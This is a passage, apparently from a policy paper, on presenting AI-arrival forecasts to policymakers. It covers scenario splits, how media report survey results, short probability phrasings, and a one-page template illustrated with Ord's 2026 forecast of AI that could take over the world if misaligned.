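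A scenario without a prominent probability can be mistaken for a prediction, as happened when newspapers treated the year in *AI 2027* as its authors' forecast. It is better to divide the whole distribution into parts and write a scenario for each. For the running example, these could be arrival within 4 years (32%), arrival between years 4 and 18 (58%), and a longer wait (10%). The percentages add up to 100%, so the scenarios cover every possibility, and readers can see that early arrival is plausible but not the most likely outcome. In related work by the Bank's staff, *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical tools for checking whether a set of scenarios captures the main risks to the economy.

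### If people remember only one number

One possible objection is that all this is pointless because audiences will remember one number and forget the rest. Adamczewski holds a version of this view. He looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results that cited the 2023 ESPAI survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI (all tasks) or FAOL (all occupations). The median date for FAOL is 69 years later than the one for HLMI. Six articles gave only the HLMI result and one gave both, although the survey's paper had given the two equal prominence.

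The count covers only seven articles, and although it shows that writers choose one milestone, it doesn't show that they drop the range around it. It does suggest that publishing balanced results isn't enough to get balanced reporting. Adamczewski concludes that forecasters should write the short version themselves and include two points from the distribution. His wording for the merged ESPAI forecast is that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to become feasible by 2048, but probably will (80%) by 2103. This puts a number beside each probability word, as Budescu recommends. To shorten the sentence, a journalist would have to remove half of it, which is more noticeable than dropping a range in brackets.

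Readers of Ord's essay disagreed about how many numbers an audience can follow. One suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, since American universities already report students' test scores similarly, or five percentiles from the 5th to the 95th for those who want more. Another thought three numbers would confuse more than nine people in ten, and asked for something usable in conversation. Ord offered a sentence without percentages, saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and consider it probable by 2040.

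Nobody in the discussion had tested these options. Ord's sentence is easy to remember, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%, so it needs a number after each date. Readers easily mistake quartiles for a wider interval. For a policymaker, the best short form is probably the probabilities for two dates that matter to them. For the running example, this would be "about a 30% chance within this term of office, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 18 years". The 10%, 50% and 90% dates can go on the next page, where an analyst will look for them.

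### A one-page template

The table below lists what that page should contain, using Ord's forecast from early 2026 as the example. The right-hand column shows whether he supplied each item.

| Item | Entry | Did the author supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Yes, as a loose definition |
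| Date of the forecast | Early 2026 | Yes |
| Conditions | None stated | **No** |
| Chance of never | Not stated, but at most 10% if the 90% date has no hidden condition | **No** |
| 10% date | About 2029 (3 years) | Yes |
| 50% date | 2038 | Yes |
| 90% date | About 2126 (100 years) | Yes |
| Chance by January 2029, the end of the current US presidential term | About 10% | Follows from the 10% date |
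| Chance by January 2033, the end of the next term | About 30% | **No**, interpolated here |
| Source of the curve | Personal judgement, published as a graph | Partly, with no formula |
| Spread among experts | Medians from 2030 (Kokotajlo) to 2045 (Ege Erdil) | Yes, but for different milestones |
| What would change the estimate | Not stated | **No** |

Ord wrote an essay about planning, not a formal forecast, but he gave more information than most people do. His numbers also agree with each other. A lognormal through his 10% and 50% dates implies a 21% chance of arrival within five years, close to his separate estimate of about 1 in 5. The same curve puts the 90% date at 48 years, less than half of his 100. His tail is therefore much heavier than a lognormal's, so an analyst shouldn't use a lognormal for late dates.

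It matters more that Ord doesn't say what his forecast is conditional on. He discusses wars, export controls and a burst investment bubble as possible events before AI arrives, which suggests that his forecast allows for them. But a minister considering a ban on training larger models would need to know whether the 10% chance of AI arriving by January 2029 already accounts for the possibility of such a ban, and Ord could clarify this in one added sentence.

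A critic also objected to the event Ord had chosen, arguing that people could disagree for years about whether an AI system is able to take over the world. Ord replied that he knew of no sharper definition that served the same purpose. If he had forecast something checkable, such as AI replacing 99% of fully remote jobs, he would have needed a second forecast of how that relates to the dangers he cares about. The date would also have depended on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with people for legal or personal reasons. A briefing can give dates for both the event that matters to the policymaker and a measurable milestone that the forecaster expects to come before it. Officials can then see whether the milestone is arriving early or late while they still have time to act.
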